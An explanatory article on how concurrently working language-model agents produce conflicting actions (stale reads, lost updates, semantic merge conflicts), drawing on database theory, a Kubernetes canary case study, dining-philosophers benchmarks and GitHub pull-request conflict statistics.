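# Conflicting actions in multi-agent language-model systems: causes, evidence and defences

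## What is a conflicting action when several AI agents share one system?

Conflicting actions are actions by different AI agents whose combined effect is wrong or contradictory, whether or not each action is correct alone. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools that read or change something outside the model, such as a file, a database, a mailbox or a cluster of servers. A multi-agent system is several of these agents working on one task or in one environment. People use several agents because the work may go faster and no single agent has to keep track of all of it. But agents that share files or other resources can interfere with each other. For example, one may rename a function while another is writing code that calls it by its old name. Both may finish their assignments correctly and still leave a program that does not run.

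Database researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s, because two programs that change the same records at once can spoil each other's results. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Language-model agents are slower than those programs and retain what they read in a different way.

### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A language model produces only text, so it relies on other software to act. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains the process for the company's Claude models. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. An agent is this loop, repeated until the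 model stops making tool calls.

The context window is all the text that the model can draw on when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory". Requests, results and replies accumulate in it, and earlier ones normally stay unchanged.

An agent can act on a value that another agent has since changed. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centres on this problem in agents that run at the same time. Suppose an agent reads a setting x and gets the value v0, which stays in its context as text. If another agent then changes x to v1, that text stays the same, and the first agent will go on treating v0 as the value of x until it reads x again or the software around it sends a notice of the change.

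Developers can shorten a long context using Anthropic's tools for clearing old tool results or replacing earlier parts of the context with a summary. Neither method brings the value up to date. A summary may repeat v0, and clearing the result doesn't remove the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

### Reads, writes and shared state

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers of multi-agent systems should prioritize concurrency control, meaning the locks, checks and retries that keep simultaneous users of a database from spoiling each other's work. They first divide agents' actions into reads, such as opening a file, which leave the environment unchanged, and writes, which change it. Sending a message is a write because it changes the recipient's mailbox.

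An agent's context and reasoning are private state, because no other agent can edit them directly. Shared state is anything that more than one agent can read or change. Agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have both kinds. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate has its own context window, and a new teammate does not receive the conversation history of the agent that started it. The teammates share the project's files, a task list and a set of mailboxes, which are themselves ordinary files on disk.

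Reasoning changes nothing outside the agent, but Yang and colleagues say it takes seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. If an agent reads a file, reasons for two minutes and then writes, any other agent may have changed the file in the meantime, perhaps several times.

Lyu and colleagues also divide writes by whether they depend on the old value. A blind write, such as overwriting a configuration key, sets a value regardless of the old one, and repeating it does no harm. A read-modify-write, such as adding an entry to a list, uses the old value, and repeating it may add the entry twice. The difference matters when someone has to repair a write that was applied in the wrong order, though an agent working alone can mostly ignore it.

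The database definition of a conflict is broader than the one that matters for agents. In *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) define two actions as conflicting if different transactions perform them on the same item and at least one is a write. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. By this definition, an agent that scans a log file conflicts with another that later appends a line to it, even though, as Lyu and colleagues point out, the new line may change nothing that the first agent relied on. Actions that conflict in the database sense may produce a wrong result, but they conflict in the sense that matters to the agents' users only if the result is actually wrong.

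### Four failures

Yang and colleagues describe four failures that people usually put down to poor coordination or communication.

Their main example is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since the first agent read it. Agent A opens `utils.py`, a file of helper functions, and starts writing `main.py`, which imports the function `f_A` from it. Meanwhile, agent B tidies up `utils.py` and renames the function `func_A`. A then saves `main.py`. Each agent has done its job, but the program fails because `main.py` imports a name that no longer exists. A stale read can also cause damage outside the shared system. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs a case in which a booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation, while the user moves the trip to 21 June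 through another agent. The booking agent submits the old date, so the flight is booked for the wrong day even though the trip record is correct.

In a lost update, one agent's write silently overwrites another's. Suppose agent A speeds up one function in `utils.py` while agent B fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. Both start from the same version and save the whole file, so whoever saves second restores the old text of the function the other changed. Berenson and colleagues give a numerical example in which two transactions both read a value of 100. One adds 20 and stores 120. The other then adds 30 to the 100 it read and stores 130. The result should be 150, but no error is reported. Khan reproduced a silent loss of this kind in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and Anthropic warns users of agent teams that two teammates editing one file "leads to overwrites".

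A stale correction is one that an agent reads only after it has started acting on the original message. In the original example, agent A broadcasts a plan, agent B sends out a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. This can also happen with only two agents. Suppose A asks B to delete the old backups, then writes again to say that one of them is still needed. B is in the middle of a long step and doesn't read the second message until it has deleted them all. Anyone who checks the log later will see that A sent the correction.

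Yang and colleagues call the last failure action-message desynchronisation. They describe it in game worlds such as Minecraft, where agents both talk and build. For example, agent A might post that a chest holds iron for agent B's tools, then use the iron for another job. B crosses the map and finds the chest empty. The message was true when A sent it, but A's later action made it false.

The stale correction, the empty chest and the lost update all involve an agent acting on something it learned earlier that is no longer true. Yang and colleagues analyse the stale correction as a stale read in which a message takes the place of the file. In a lost update, the agent also writes its outdated copy over the newer one.

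### Consistency, isolation and serializability

Two properties from database theory, consistency and isolation, explain what went wrong in all four cases. Consistency, as Yang and colleagues use the word, applies to the whole system and requires the combined effects of all the agents' actions to be compatible. Two agents that each assume sole use of the same machine, for instance, violate it. Isolation applies to each agent's own run, which should proceed as if no other agent were there. The renamed function violates consistency because the two files contradict each other, and isolation because A's reading of `utils.py` went out of date while A was still relying on it.

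Isolation comes in degrees. Serializability, a very strong one, requires a concurrent run to end as if the agents had run one after another in some order, no matter which. Lyu and colleagues give two conditions for this in agent systems. Every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and every object must end in the state that order would have produced.

Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, give an example of an outcome that fails this test. Their example uses database transactions; this version uses agents. A hospital needs at least one doctor on call, and Alice and Bob are both on call. One agent has the job of taking Alice off call and another of taking Bob off, each only if at least two doctors are on call at the time. If one agent finishes before the other starts, the first counts two doctors and removes its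 doctor, and the second counts one and leaves its doctor on call. If both agents count before either makes a change, both count two and remove their doctors, leaving nobody on call, which could not happen in either order.

We can check whether a run matches a serial order by working out which transactions must come before others. Alice's agent read Bob's entry before Bob's agent changed it, so Alice's agent must come first in any equivalent serial order. Bob's agent also read Alice's entry before Alice's agent changed it, so Bob's agent must come first too. They can't both come first, so no serial order is equivalent to this run. For larger cases, we can draw a point for each transaction and an arrow from each one to any that must come after it. If the arrows form a loop, the run matches no serial order.

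The two agents in this example changed different entries. A rule against two agents writing to the same item would have allowed both changes, so preventing lost updates is not enough to make a run serializable.

Ports and Grittner value serializability because it lets developers check each transaction by itself. If a transaction does the right thing when it runs alone, it also does so in any mix of transactions. Serializability doesn't help when an agent would have made the same mistake on its own. It also slows the database, and PostgreSQL, the widely used database on which Ports and Grittner worked, still ran at its weakest isolation level by default after they added the serializable one.

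### Three layers at which code changes conflict

Programmers often give each agent its own copy of the code, called a branch, so that the agents don't have to share a folder. A version-control program such as Git then merges the branches. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) distinguish three layers at which merging can fail.

When changes conflict at the textual layer, Git cannot combine them. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) gives the example of a loop that originally runs to 10. One branch changes the limit to 5, the other changes the same line to 20, and Git has no basis for choosing. Git also stops the merge if one agent has edited a file that the other has deleted. Somebody has to resolve these conflicts, but Git does report them.

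A build conflict occurs when edits merge in Git without a warning but the merged program doesn't compile. For example, one agent changes a function so that it needs an extra input, while another agent adds a call elsewhere in the code that uses the old inputs. Merge tools compare lines, so two incompatible edits can merge without a warning even if only one line separates them, according to *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023).

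In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) adapts an example from jsoup, an open-source project. A method called `cleanText` tidies text and unnecessarily calls a whitespace-normalising function twice. Two developers notice the redundancy, and each deletes a different call. Either deletion alone would have been an improvement. Because the deletions are a few lines apart, they merge cleanly and the program builds, but neither call is left and the extra spaces stay in. A test for extra spaces passes on the original program and on each developer's version, and fails only on the merged one.

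Da Silva and colleagues built a tool that generates such tests automatically. In its best configuration, it found nine of the 28 conflicts between human developers in their sample. Since a tool designed to find such conflicts missed most of them, there is little reason to expect an ordinary merge check to do better with conflicts between agents.

The layer at which a conflict appears depends on the programming language as well as the mistake. In Java, the renamed function would cause a build conflict. `utils.py` and `main.py` are in Python, where no compiler checks the imported name, so the error appears only when someone runs the code. If the two agents save into one folder without branches, Git has nothing to merge, so it gives no textual warning when one agent overwrites the other's changes (a lost update).

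### How much of this is a concurrency problem?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures people blame on coordination or communication are really failures of concurrency control. They limit this claim to systems in which agents read or change shared state, such as code repositories, memories, message buffers and game worlds, during long stretches of reasoning. They expect the risk of these failures to be lower when agents work on separate inputs, where poor reasoning or planning may be the greater obstacle.

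They argue that as the number of agents grows, the probability of a conflict approaches certainty "regardless of model quality". They give no formula, but a simple calculation illustrates the likely reasoning. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 2% chance of a conflict, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict would be 1 − 0.98<sup>45</sup>, or about 60%. With thirty agents and 435 pairs, it would be over 99.9%. Real pairs are not independent, and a sensible division of the work would lower the 2%. A better model might also lower it by re-reading a file before writing to it. The risk does grow with the number of agents, but model quality probably matters more than they allow.

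The mechanism is better supported than the claim that it explains many of the failures already on record. Yang and colleagues attribute one large category in MAST, a published taxonomy of multi-agent failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan instead argues that the taxonomy documents failures of thinking and coordination, such as repeated steps, and that concurrency failures are largely absent from it because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared state. One way to decide between these readings would be to rerun the failed tasks with the agents working one at a time and see which failures disappear.

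Conflicts between agents have three sources, and even perfect concurrency control would not remove them all. First, agents may form and follow plans without an up-to-date view of each other's work, which covers all four failures that Yang and colleagues describe. Second, an agent may depart from its own stated plan. If it announces that it will leave a configuration file alone and then edits it, even a careful agent that relied on the announcement ends up with broken work. Third, agents may serve different goals. If one agent's owner wants a small server to save money and another's wants a large one for speed, each agent will reverse the other's setting. Running the agents strictly one after the other makes the run serializable by definition, but the last agent to run still overrules the other.

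## How can agents that each act correctly leave a system in a wrong state?

Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents working on a live cluster of servers. Each step was reasonable given what the agent taking it had read, but together the agents left the cluster in a state that running them one after the other, in either order, would not have produced.

### A canary on the wrong image

The cluster runs Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. For each service, Kubernetes keeps a record called a deployment, which specifies a container image (a packaged copy of the service's software) and how many copies of it to run. A faulty release has put a wrong image on three deployments, named `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`. Agent A has to find every affected deployment and restore the right image, without being told how many there are. The task comes from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's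 benchmark for agents that repair cloud systems.

Agent B has to prepare a canary release of `geo`. A canary is a second deployment of a service that takes a small share of real traffic, so engineers can catch a problem before it reaches everyone. B must read the image `geo` currently uses and create a new deployment, `geo-canary`, with the same image. The canary starts with no running copies and waits for the next release window.

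The agents run at the same time. By about 4.5 seconds, A has listed the deployments, found three with the wrong image, and assumed there are no others to fix. By about 6 seconds, B has read the image of `geo`, which is still wrong, and by about 8 seconds it has created the canary with that image. At about 16 seconds A corrects `geo`, and it also corrects the other two. Both agents report success. The run takes 31.8 seconds and leaves three repaired services and a canary on the wrong image. No alarm goes off, because the canary has no running copies. The fault will show only when the canary receives users' traffic in the release window.

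Running the agents one after the other takes 50.2 seconds, and the canary ends up on the right image in either order. If A goes first, B copies an image that A has already repaired. If B goes first, it copies the bad image, but A then lists the deployments, finds four mismatches instead of three and repairs them all, including the canary.

| Run | Image that B copies | Deployments that A repairs | Canary ends on |
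|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | repaired | three | right image |
| B, then A | bad | four, including the canary | right image |
| Both at once | bad | three | bad image |

In the concurrent run, each agent saw the cluster as if it had gone first. B read the image of `geo` before A changed it, so B must come before A in any equivalent serial order. A read the list of deployments before B added to it, so A must also come before B. Database researchers call each of these links an antidependency, meaning that one transaction writes something that another has already read. The two antidependencies, one from B to A and the other from A to B, form a loop, as in the case of the two doctors on call.

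Either arrow alone would have been harmless. If A had listed the deployments at nine seconds instead of four, it would have found the canary, and the run would have ended as if B had gone first. A few seconds' difference in timing can therefore determine whether these two agents break the cluster, which makes the fault hard to reproduce.

### Was either agent at fault?

Lyu and colleagues define a correct agent as one that finishes its task when it runs alone from a state in which the task's assumptions hold. They also require that those assumptions still hold for whichever agent goes second, whatever the order. If both conditions are met and the combined run still goes wrong, the cause must be the overlap between the agents' runs. If the tasks can't be done in either order, whoever set them is at fault.

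The usual advice to re-read a value just before using it would not have helped B. B created the canary at about 8 seconds, and the image of `geo` did not change until about 16, so B would have read the same bad image again. A's list was out of date by the time A acted. All three repairs on it were still right, but the harm came from A not making a fourth that was also needed.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from this that "no stronger model would act differently". That goes too far, because A had a second chance. Its closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. If B had gone first, the same canary would have counted as one of the mismatches A had to repair. A more careful model might have compared the canary's image with the right one and fixed it. But if B had read the image early and created the canary after A had finished, no check by A could have found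 it.

Khan provides some evidence that the design of a system matters more than the model. Stale reads appeared in 20 out of 20 runs of designs where agents read shared state and later write based on it, and in no runs of designs without that pattern. The results were identical for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three models are small and Khan's test ran the susceptible designs in a form that always made the agents overlap, which gave a careful model little opportunity to avoid the error.

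The canary case is one of ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues tested. They took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. To each they added a second agent whose task would interfere with the first, and they ran every pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended in a state that could have resulted from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. In the canary case, locks, retries and targeted repair each got the canary onto the right image. The 13% doesn't measure how often agents collide in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the pairs to collide, and the original benchmark tasks never compete for the same object.

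### Why separate things to write are not enough

A common precaution is to give each agent different things to change, which prevents lost updates. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, are told to edit different files.

The agents in the canary case already kept to such a division. A changed only existing deployments, and B only created a new one. They still conflicted because B read an image that A could change, and A read a list that B could add to. The renamed-function case has the same structure, with one agent writing `main.py` and the other `utils.py`.

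Separating the reads as well would make the work impossible, because A has to look at the whole cluster to find every affected deployment, and B has to look at `geo` to copy it. Even writes are often hard to divide in advance. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents work out their plans as they go. In this case, A could not know which deployments it would change until it had listed them.

Even if each agent had worked on its own copy of the deployment records and the results had been merged at the end, the canary would still have been on the bad image. The copies would have merged without conflicts, because one had three edited records and the other had one new record. In any case, a live cluster can't be copied and merged back.

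The run broke an unwritten rule that the canary should use the same image as the live `geo`. The rule links something A writes to something B writes, and neither agent was responsible for maintaining it. It would have been better to assign `geo` and its canary to one agent, but someone would have had to notice the connection before the work started. That is easy for two deployments with similar names and much harder for two functions in different parts of a large program.

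### Slow reasoning and broad reading

Two ordinary scripts could make the same mistake, but scripts that finish in milliseconds would rarely overlap. Language-model agents overlap for longer because they spend far more time reasoning than acting, a gap that Yang and colleagues call a "temporal asymmetry".

Suppose that writes that matter to an agent arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. If the agent acts a time t after reading, the chance that at least one such write arrives in between is 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is the average rate of writes. For an agent that reasons for three minutes, rt is 0.3 and the chance is about 26%. For a database transaction that takes 50 milliseconds, the chance is about 0.008%.

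| Time between reading and acting | Chance that a relevant write arrives first |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.008% |
| 10 seconds | 1.7% |
| 3 minutes | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 95% |

The rate of one write every ten minutes is invented, and a different rate would change all these figures. Real writes also come in bursts, often because several agents have started related work together, and many do no damage. But the ratio between the first and third rows, roughly 3,000 to one, depends mostly on how long the agent takes. Yang and colleagues list faster inference among the ways to reduce conflicts, and halving the three minutes would bring the 26% down to about 14%.

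Agents also read a lot of material. Lyu and colleagues observe that they search entire code repositories, list everything in a section of a cluster and fetch surrounding material in case it is useful. Each extra item adds its own rate of change to r. If a file changes once every ten hours on average, there is a 0.5% chance that it will change while an agent relies on it for three minutes. If the agent relies on a hundred such files, and they change independently, the chance that at least one will change in that time is 39%.

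The hundred-file figure is an upper limit in practice, because an agent seldom relies on everything it has read. But the software around the agent can detect only which files it opened, not which ones its plan depends on, so it can't easily separate the changes that matter from the ones that don't.

### Deciding at the same moment

Agents can also interfere with each other when all their information is current. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a puzzle the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Some philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they reach a deadlock, in which each waits for a neighbour to give up the other fork and nobody eats.

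In DPBench, a separate instance of the same language model plays each philosopher. On each turn, it is told which forks it holds and whether the forks beside it are free, but it can't see the rest of the table. It can take the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. In the simultaneous version, all the philosophers choose from the same state of the table. In the turn-by-turn version, they choose one at a time, and each sees the results of earlier choices. A run lasts up to 30 timesteps. The prompt includes an explanation of the danger of deadlock and an instruction to avoid it.

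The table gives the results for five philosophers who couldn't send messages. The last row is a baseline that picks its actions at random.

| Model | Deadlocks, all at once | Deadlocks, in turn | Meals per timestep, all at once | Meals per timestep, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
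| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. Each figure rests on only 20 or 30 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 is 11% to 47%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari blame the models' tendency to reason alike. In one run with three philosophers, all three GPT-5.2 agents decided to take the right fork first because they reasoned that a consistent order would help. A consistent order prevents deadlock if it makes neighbours compete for the same first fork. Here each agent took a different fork, so none could get a second and the run ended in deadlock. Agents that choose at random do better because they seldom all make the same choice.

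The benchmark ends a run as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, on the assumption that none of them will release it. But releasing a fork is one of the four permitted actions, so some of these runs might have recovered if they had continued.

Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini and from 77% to 17% for Llama. Deadlock here requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, so a single agent that acts differently prevents it. Conflicts between pairs of agents, by contrast, become more likely as the number of pairs grows. With three philosophers, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of runs, but random choice led to deadlock in about 60%, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari dropped that setting from the revised paper because they could learn little about strategy from it.

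### Messages that arrive too late

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also let the philosophers send their neighbours a short message with each action. With GPT-5.2, deadlocks rose from 5 runs in 20 to 13. The rates for the other four models rose in some cases and fell in others, by amounts that could be chance. The messages arrived one timestep late, so by the time a philosopher read that its neighbour was about to take a fork, the neighbour had already acted. In the first version of the study, the agents also did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time.

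Messages worked much better when the agents exchanged them before anyone acted. With a single message per action, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a deadlock rate of 87%. With three rounds of discussion before each action, it had no deadlocks in 20 runs, and with five rounds it had one. Giving the agents a record of the last three or five timesteps made no detectable difference, perhaps because past moves are little help in predicting a neighbour's next move. These variations used only Gemini, so other models may respond differently.

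### What taking turns costs

Taking turns removed the deadlocks for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked, and Grok 4.1 did so in a quarter of its runs. Agents that see the current state of the table can still deadlock if they take any free fork. If five philosophers each take the fork on their left in turn, every fork is free when it is taken, but the fifth philosopher completes the deadlock. To prevent this, one of them has to leave a free fork on the table when the other fork they need is already taken. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suspect that Claude and Grok tend to wait by default when they take turns, but they haven't tested this.

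The same problem appeared with newer models. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five philosophers take turns in an order that changed every round. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Unlike in DPBench, eating is a separate action and runs last only five rounds, so the figures don't show that GPT models have become worse. Agents can also fail to make progress without deadlocking. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of its 30 runs, but none of its philosophers ever ate.

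Taking turns is slow. In DPBench, the models ate between 2.6 and 5.8 times as many meals per timestep when they all acted at once as when they took turns. Agents that chose at random also ate only about a sixth as much per timestep when they took turns, although turn-taking should barely change how much they eat per decision, since their choices don't depend on what they see. Most likely, a timestep covers five decisions when everyone acts at once and only one when they take turns. If so, GPT-5.2 ate a little more per decision by taking turns, and was slower only because four philosophers waited while the fifth acted.

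These ratios probably overstate how much working in turn slows agents down. The benchmark counts meals per timestep only until a run ends, so a run that deadlocks early isn't penalised for the meals it never serves. The slowdown is also smaller with only two agents. In the canary case, working in turn took 58% longer, and across their ten pairs Lyu and colleagues found that uncoordinated agents were about 1.5 times as fast as agents working in turn. The speedup is less than double because the slower of the two tasks sets the finishing time.

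In the dining philosophers experiment, a fixed rule worked better than both arrangements. Hasan and BusiReddyGari numbered the philosophers and told the even ones to take the right fork first and the odd ones the left. With all five still acting at once, the philosophers run by Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks in 20 runs and ate 0.733 meals per timestep, about 13 times the rate when taking turns, although they shared the meals less evenly. Telling the philosophers to wait occasionally before reaching for a fork also prevented every deadlock but produced only 0.275 meals per timestep. The numbered rule works because everybody knows in advance which two forks each philosopher will need. Agent A had no such advance knowledge, and the deployment it missed did not exist when it checked.

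## How often do agents' changes collide in practice?

Most available figures come from GitHub, a site where people store and share code, because Git keeps enough history for researchers to repeat a merge months later. When a coding agent finishes a piece of work there, it usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the project's main branch. A person or an automated rule then merges or closes the request. Textual conflicts are common among these requests. Semantic conflicts are harder to count, and researchers have not yet measured how often they occur in everyday work.

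### Agents' requests against the main branch

The largest count comes from Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*. They started with AIDev, a public collection of about 930,000 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. For each request they studied, they took the latest version of the agent's branch and the version of the branch it was meant to join, ran an ordinary Git merge on their own copy, and recorded whether it failed. They could do this for 107,026 requests, and 29,609 of them (27.67%) had a textual conflict. Half of the conflicting requests had conflicts in no more than two files, but some very large ones raised the average to 4.4 files and 540 lines.

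The conflict rate ranged from 15.43% for Copilot to 32.31% for Codex. A table in the same paper gives slightly lower rates of 15.24% and 31.85%. The higher figures seem to exclude 1,493 requests that are counted in the total but in neither the clean nor the conflicting group.

These differences may have little to do with the agents themselves. Requests that changed about two lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, and those that changed about 25 lines nearly 30% of the time. Above that size the rate levelled off at around a third. An agent that people use for bigger tasks would therefore conflict more often even if it worked just as carefully as the others. Conflict rates also vary between projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated that 18% of the variation in requests' underlying tendency to conflict lies between projects, after allowing for the size and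 type of the request, the agent, and the project's popularity, language and activity.

Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged requests because developers resolve any conflicts before merging, and Git doesn't preserve them. That left 142,652 requests, about 15% of the collection. If none of the excluded requests had ever conflicted, the rate across all requests would be only about 4%. The true rate must be higher, since some merged requests surely had conflicts that somebody fixed, but nobody knows how much higher. Age may also have raised the 27.67% rate, because the researchers used the current main branch for requests that were still open, so an abandoned request could pick up a conflict long after its agent had finished.

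The figure also doesn't measure how often agents' changes conflict with each other, because each merge was with the main branch, which people change too. A project with one agent and twenty human developers could have many of these conflicts.

We also can't easily tell whether agents conflict more than people do. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted merges, while theirs counts requests that were never merged. Russo compared agents' and people's requests on several other measures, but not on conflicts, because there was no way to reconstruct the same test for the human requests.

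Russo found that requests conflicted about as often in projects that use several agent products (30.8%) as in projects that use one (31.2%). If agents mostly collided with one another, we might expect more conflicts in projects with several products. But a developer can run many copies of one product at once, so the number of products is a poor measure of how many agents are working.

### Agents' requests against each other

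Xu and colleagues merged agents' pull requests directly with each other. They took requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in the more popular AIDev projects and looked for pairs that were open at the same time. They found that 79.4% of the agents' requests overlapped in time with at least one other. Ten very busy projects accounted for 91.4% of the pairs, so the researchers tested only one pair per project, 716 in total.

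Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs of requests from the same agent product (19.8%) and in 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). Git classified 57.6% of the conflicts as clashes between two edits to the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one request changed a file that the other deleted. In 15.1%, both added a file with the same name but different contents. These last two kinds suggest that the agents were organising the project in different ways, which is harder to repair than two edits to the same line.

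The gap between 19.8% and 41.7% is weak evidence that different products work badly together. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, compared the two kinds of pair within the 60 projects that had both. Same-product pairs conflicted in 17 of those projects and mixed pairs in 26, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078). The researchers also would have expected mixed pairs to conflict at a rate of 37.4%, close to the observed 41.7%, based on how often each product's requests conflicted with others from the same product. They no longer claim that mixing products causes extra conflicts. Any such effect would make little difference to the overall rate, because only 0.5% of overlapping pairs were mixed.

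A more serious problem is that many of the 167 conflicts were not between the two agents. Suppose agent A starts its branch on Monday and edits `c.py`. On Tuesday, a person changes the same lines of `c.py` on the main branch. Agent B starts from the updated main branch on Wednesday and edits only `b.py`. B's branch contains Tuesday's change, so merging it with A's branch produces a conflict between A's edit and the person's edit in `c.py`, a file that B never touched.

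In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two agents had edited no file in common. Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild each agent's own edits from a common starting point and merge them again. They could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. Without conflicts like these 48, the share of tested pairs in conflict falls from 23% to between 12% and 17%, depending on how many of the other 31 pairs would also have merged cleanly.

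Even that rate covers only one pair per project. Across all 577,045 overlapping pairs with complete lists of changed files, only 7.38% had a file in common, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and settings. Agents' changes to different files rarely conflict textually, so the conflict rate across all pairs probably can't be much above 7%. Among 5,936 pairs that shared source code files and that projects later merged, only 21.1% conflicted.

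A low rate per pair can still mean a lot of conflicts. At 1%, thirty requests open at once would produce about four.

Two requests may also be open at the same time even though their agents worked days apart, because a request stays open until somebody merges or closes it. These counts also leave out some agents that did interfere with each other. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of those pairs had no file in common. In some of them, two agents may have done the same job in different files, which Git would merge without a warning.

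### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Researchers have to run the merged program to count semantic conflicts. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) introduces STALE, a benchmark built for this purpose. The paper's opening example is a program that reads and writes prices directly in a database.

Agent A adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price the program reads so that later reads are faster. In A's version, `get_price` checks whether the item is in the cache, copies the price there from the database if it isn't, and then returns the cached price. A also changes `update_price` to write the new price to the database and delete the old copy from the cache, so the next read will fetch the new price.

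Agent B has not seen any of this. It adds a function, `bulk_update`, which writes many prices to the database at once. B's version of the program has no cache, so `bulk_update` does not clear one. The two changes merge without a conflict. If item x costs 100 at the start, the merged program behaves as follows.

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none | |
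| `get_price("x")` | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| `bulk_update({"x": 80})` | 80 | 100 | |
| `get_price("x")` | 80 | 100 | 100, but should be 80 |

Each change is correct alone, A's because every new price goes through `update_price` and B's because every read goes to the database. But A's change introduced a rule that any code that changes a price must also clear the cached copy. B could not have known about this rule, and the two changes together break it.

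Xia and colleagues measure such failures by running one set of tests on A's change, on B's change and on the two merged. Their interference count is the number of tests that fail on the merged version but pass on each change alone:

Δ = |F<sub>merged</sub> \ (F<sub>A</sub> ∪ F<sub>B</sub>)|

Each F is the set of tests that fail on that version. Suppose test 3 fails on A's change alone and test 5 fails on B's alone. If tests 3, 7 and 8 fail after the merge, the count is 2, because test 3 already failed on A's change. The count depends on how many tests cover the fault, so a single mistake may produce a count of 2.

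They first applied this to real projects, using 417 pairs of pull requests that had already been merged into Django, a popular framework for building websites. Agents redid both tasks in each pair from the same starting point, without seeing each other's work. Interference appeared in only one of the 834 runs, where it affected a single test. The first results had looked much worse, partly because some agents had edited the test files and partly because the researchers had run more tests on the combined changes than on each change alone.

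They also designed tasks to make changes collide. An agent running GPT-5.5 had to write new code that used the original version of one of 12 existing Django functions. Meanwhile, a script renamed that function, gave it a new required input or changed the type of value it returned. The merged program failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

Neither result measures how often changes collide in everyday work, and Xia and colleagues don't claim that it does. The Django requests had all been through review, where developers may already have removed any incompatibility between them. The researchers also kept only pairs whose original human versions merged cleanly, a requirement that alone excluded about 36% of one batch of candidates.

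The formula may also have missed some failures. In the price example, a test that calls `bulk_update` fails on A's change alone because the function doesn't exist there. Taken literally, the formula would leave out that test and miss the fault the example illustrates. The same goes for any test of a feature that only one of the two agents adds. For the constructed tasks, the researchers counted a run if the agent's code passed its tests on its own and failed them after the merge, which avoids this problem. Some of the difference between one run in 834 and 97% may therefore come from the way they counted.

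The 97% is high because the researchers arranged for one agent to use exactly what the script was about to break. It shows that an agent in that position almost never avoids the damage, but not how often agents end up there in ordinary work. Measuring that would take records of agents working in parallel, captured before anyone reviews or repairs the results, that include the agents' common starting point and each agent's separate changes.

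*AgentRoom* (2026) cites a semantic conflict rate of 5–10% for CodeCRDT, an earlier system in which several agents edit the same files live and software combines their edits character by character. The rate might be quite different for agents that work on separate branches.

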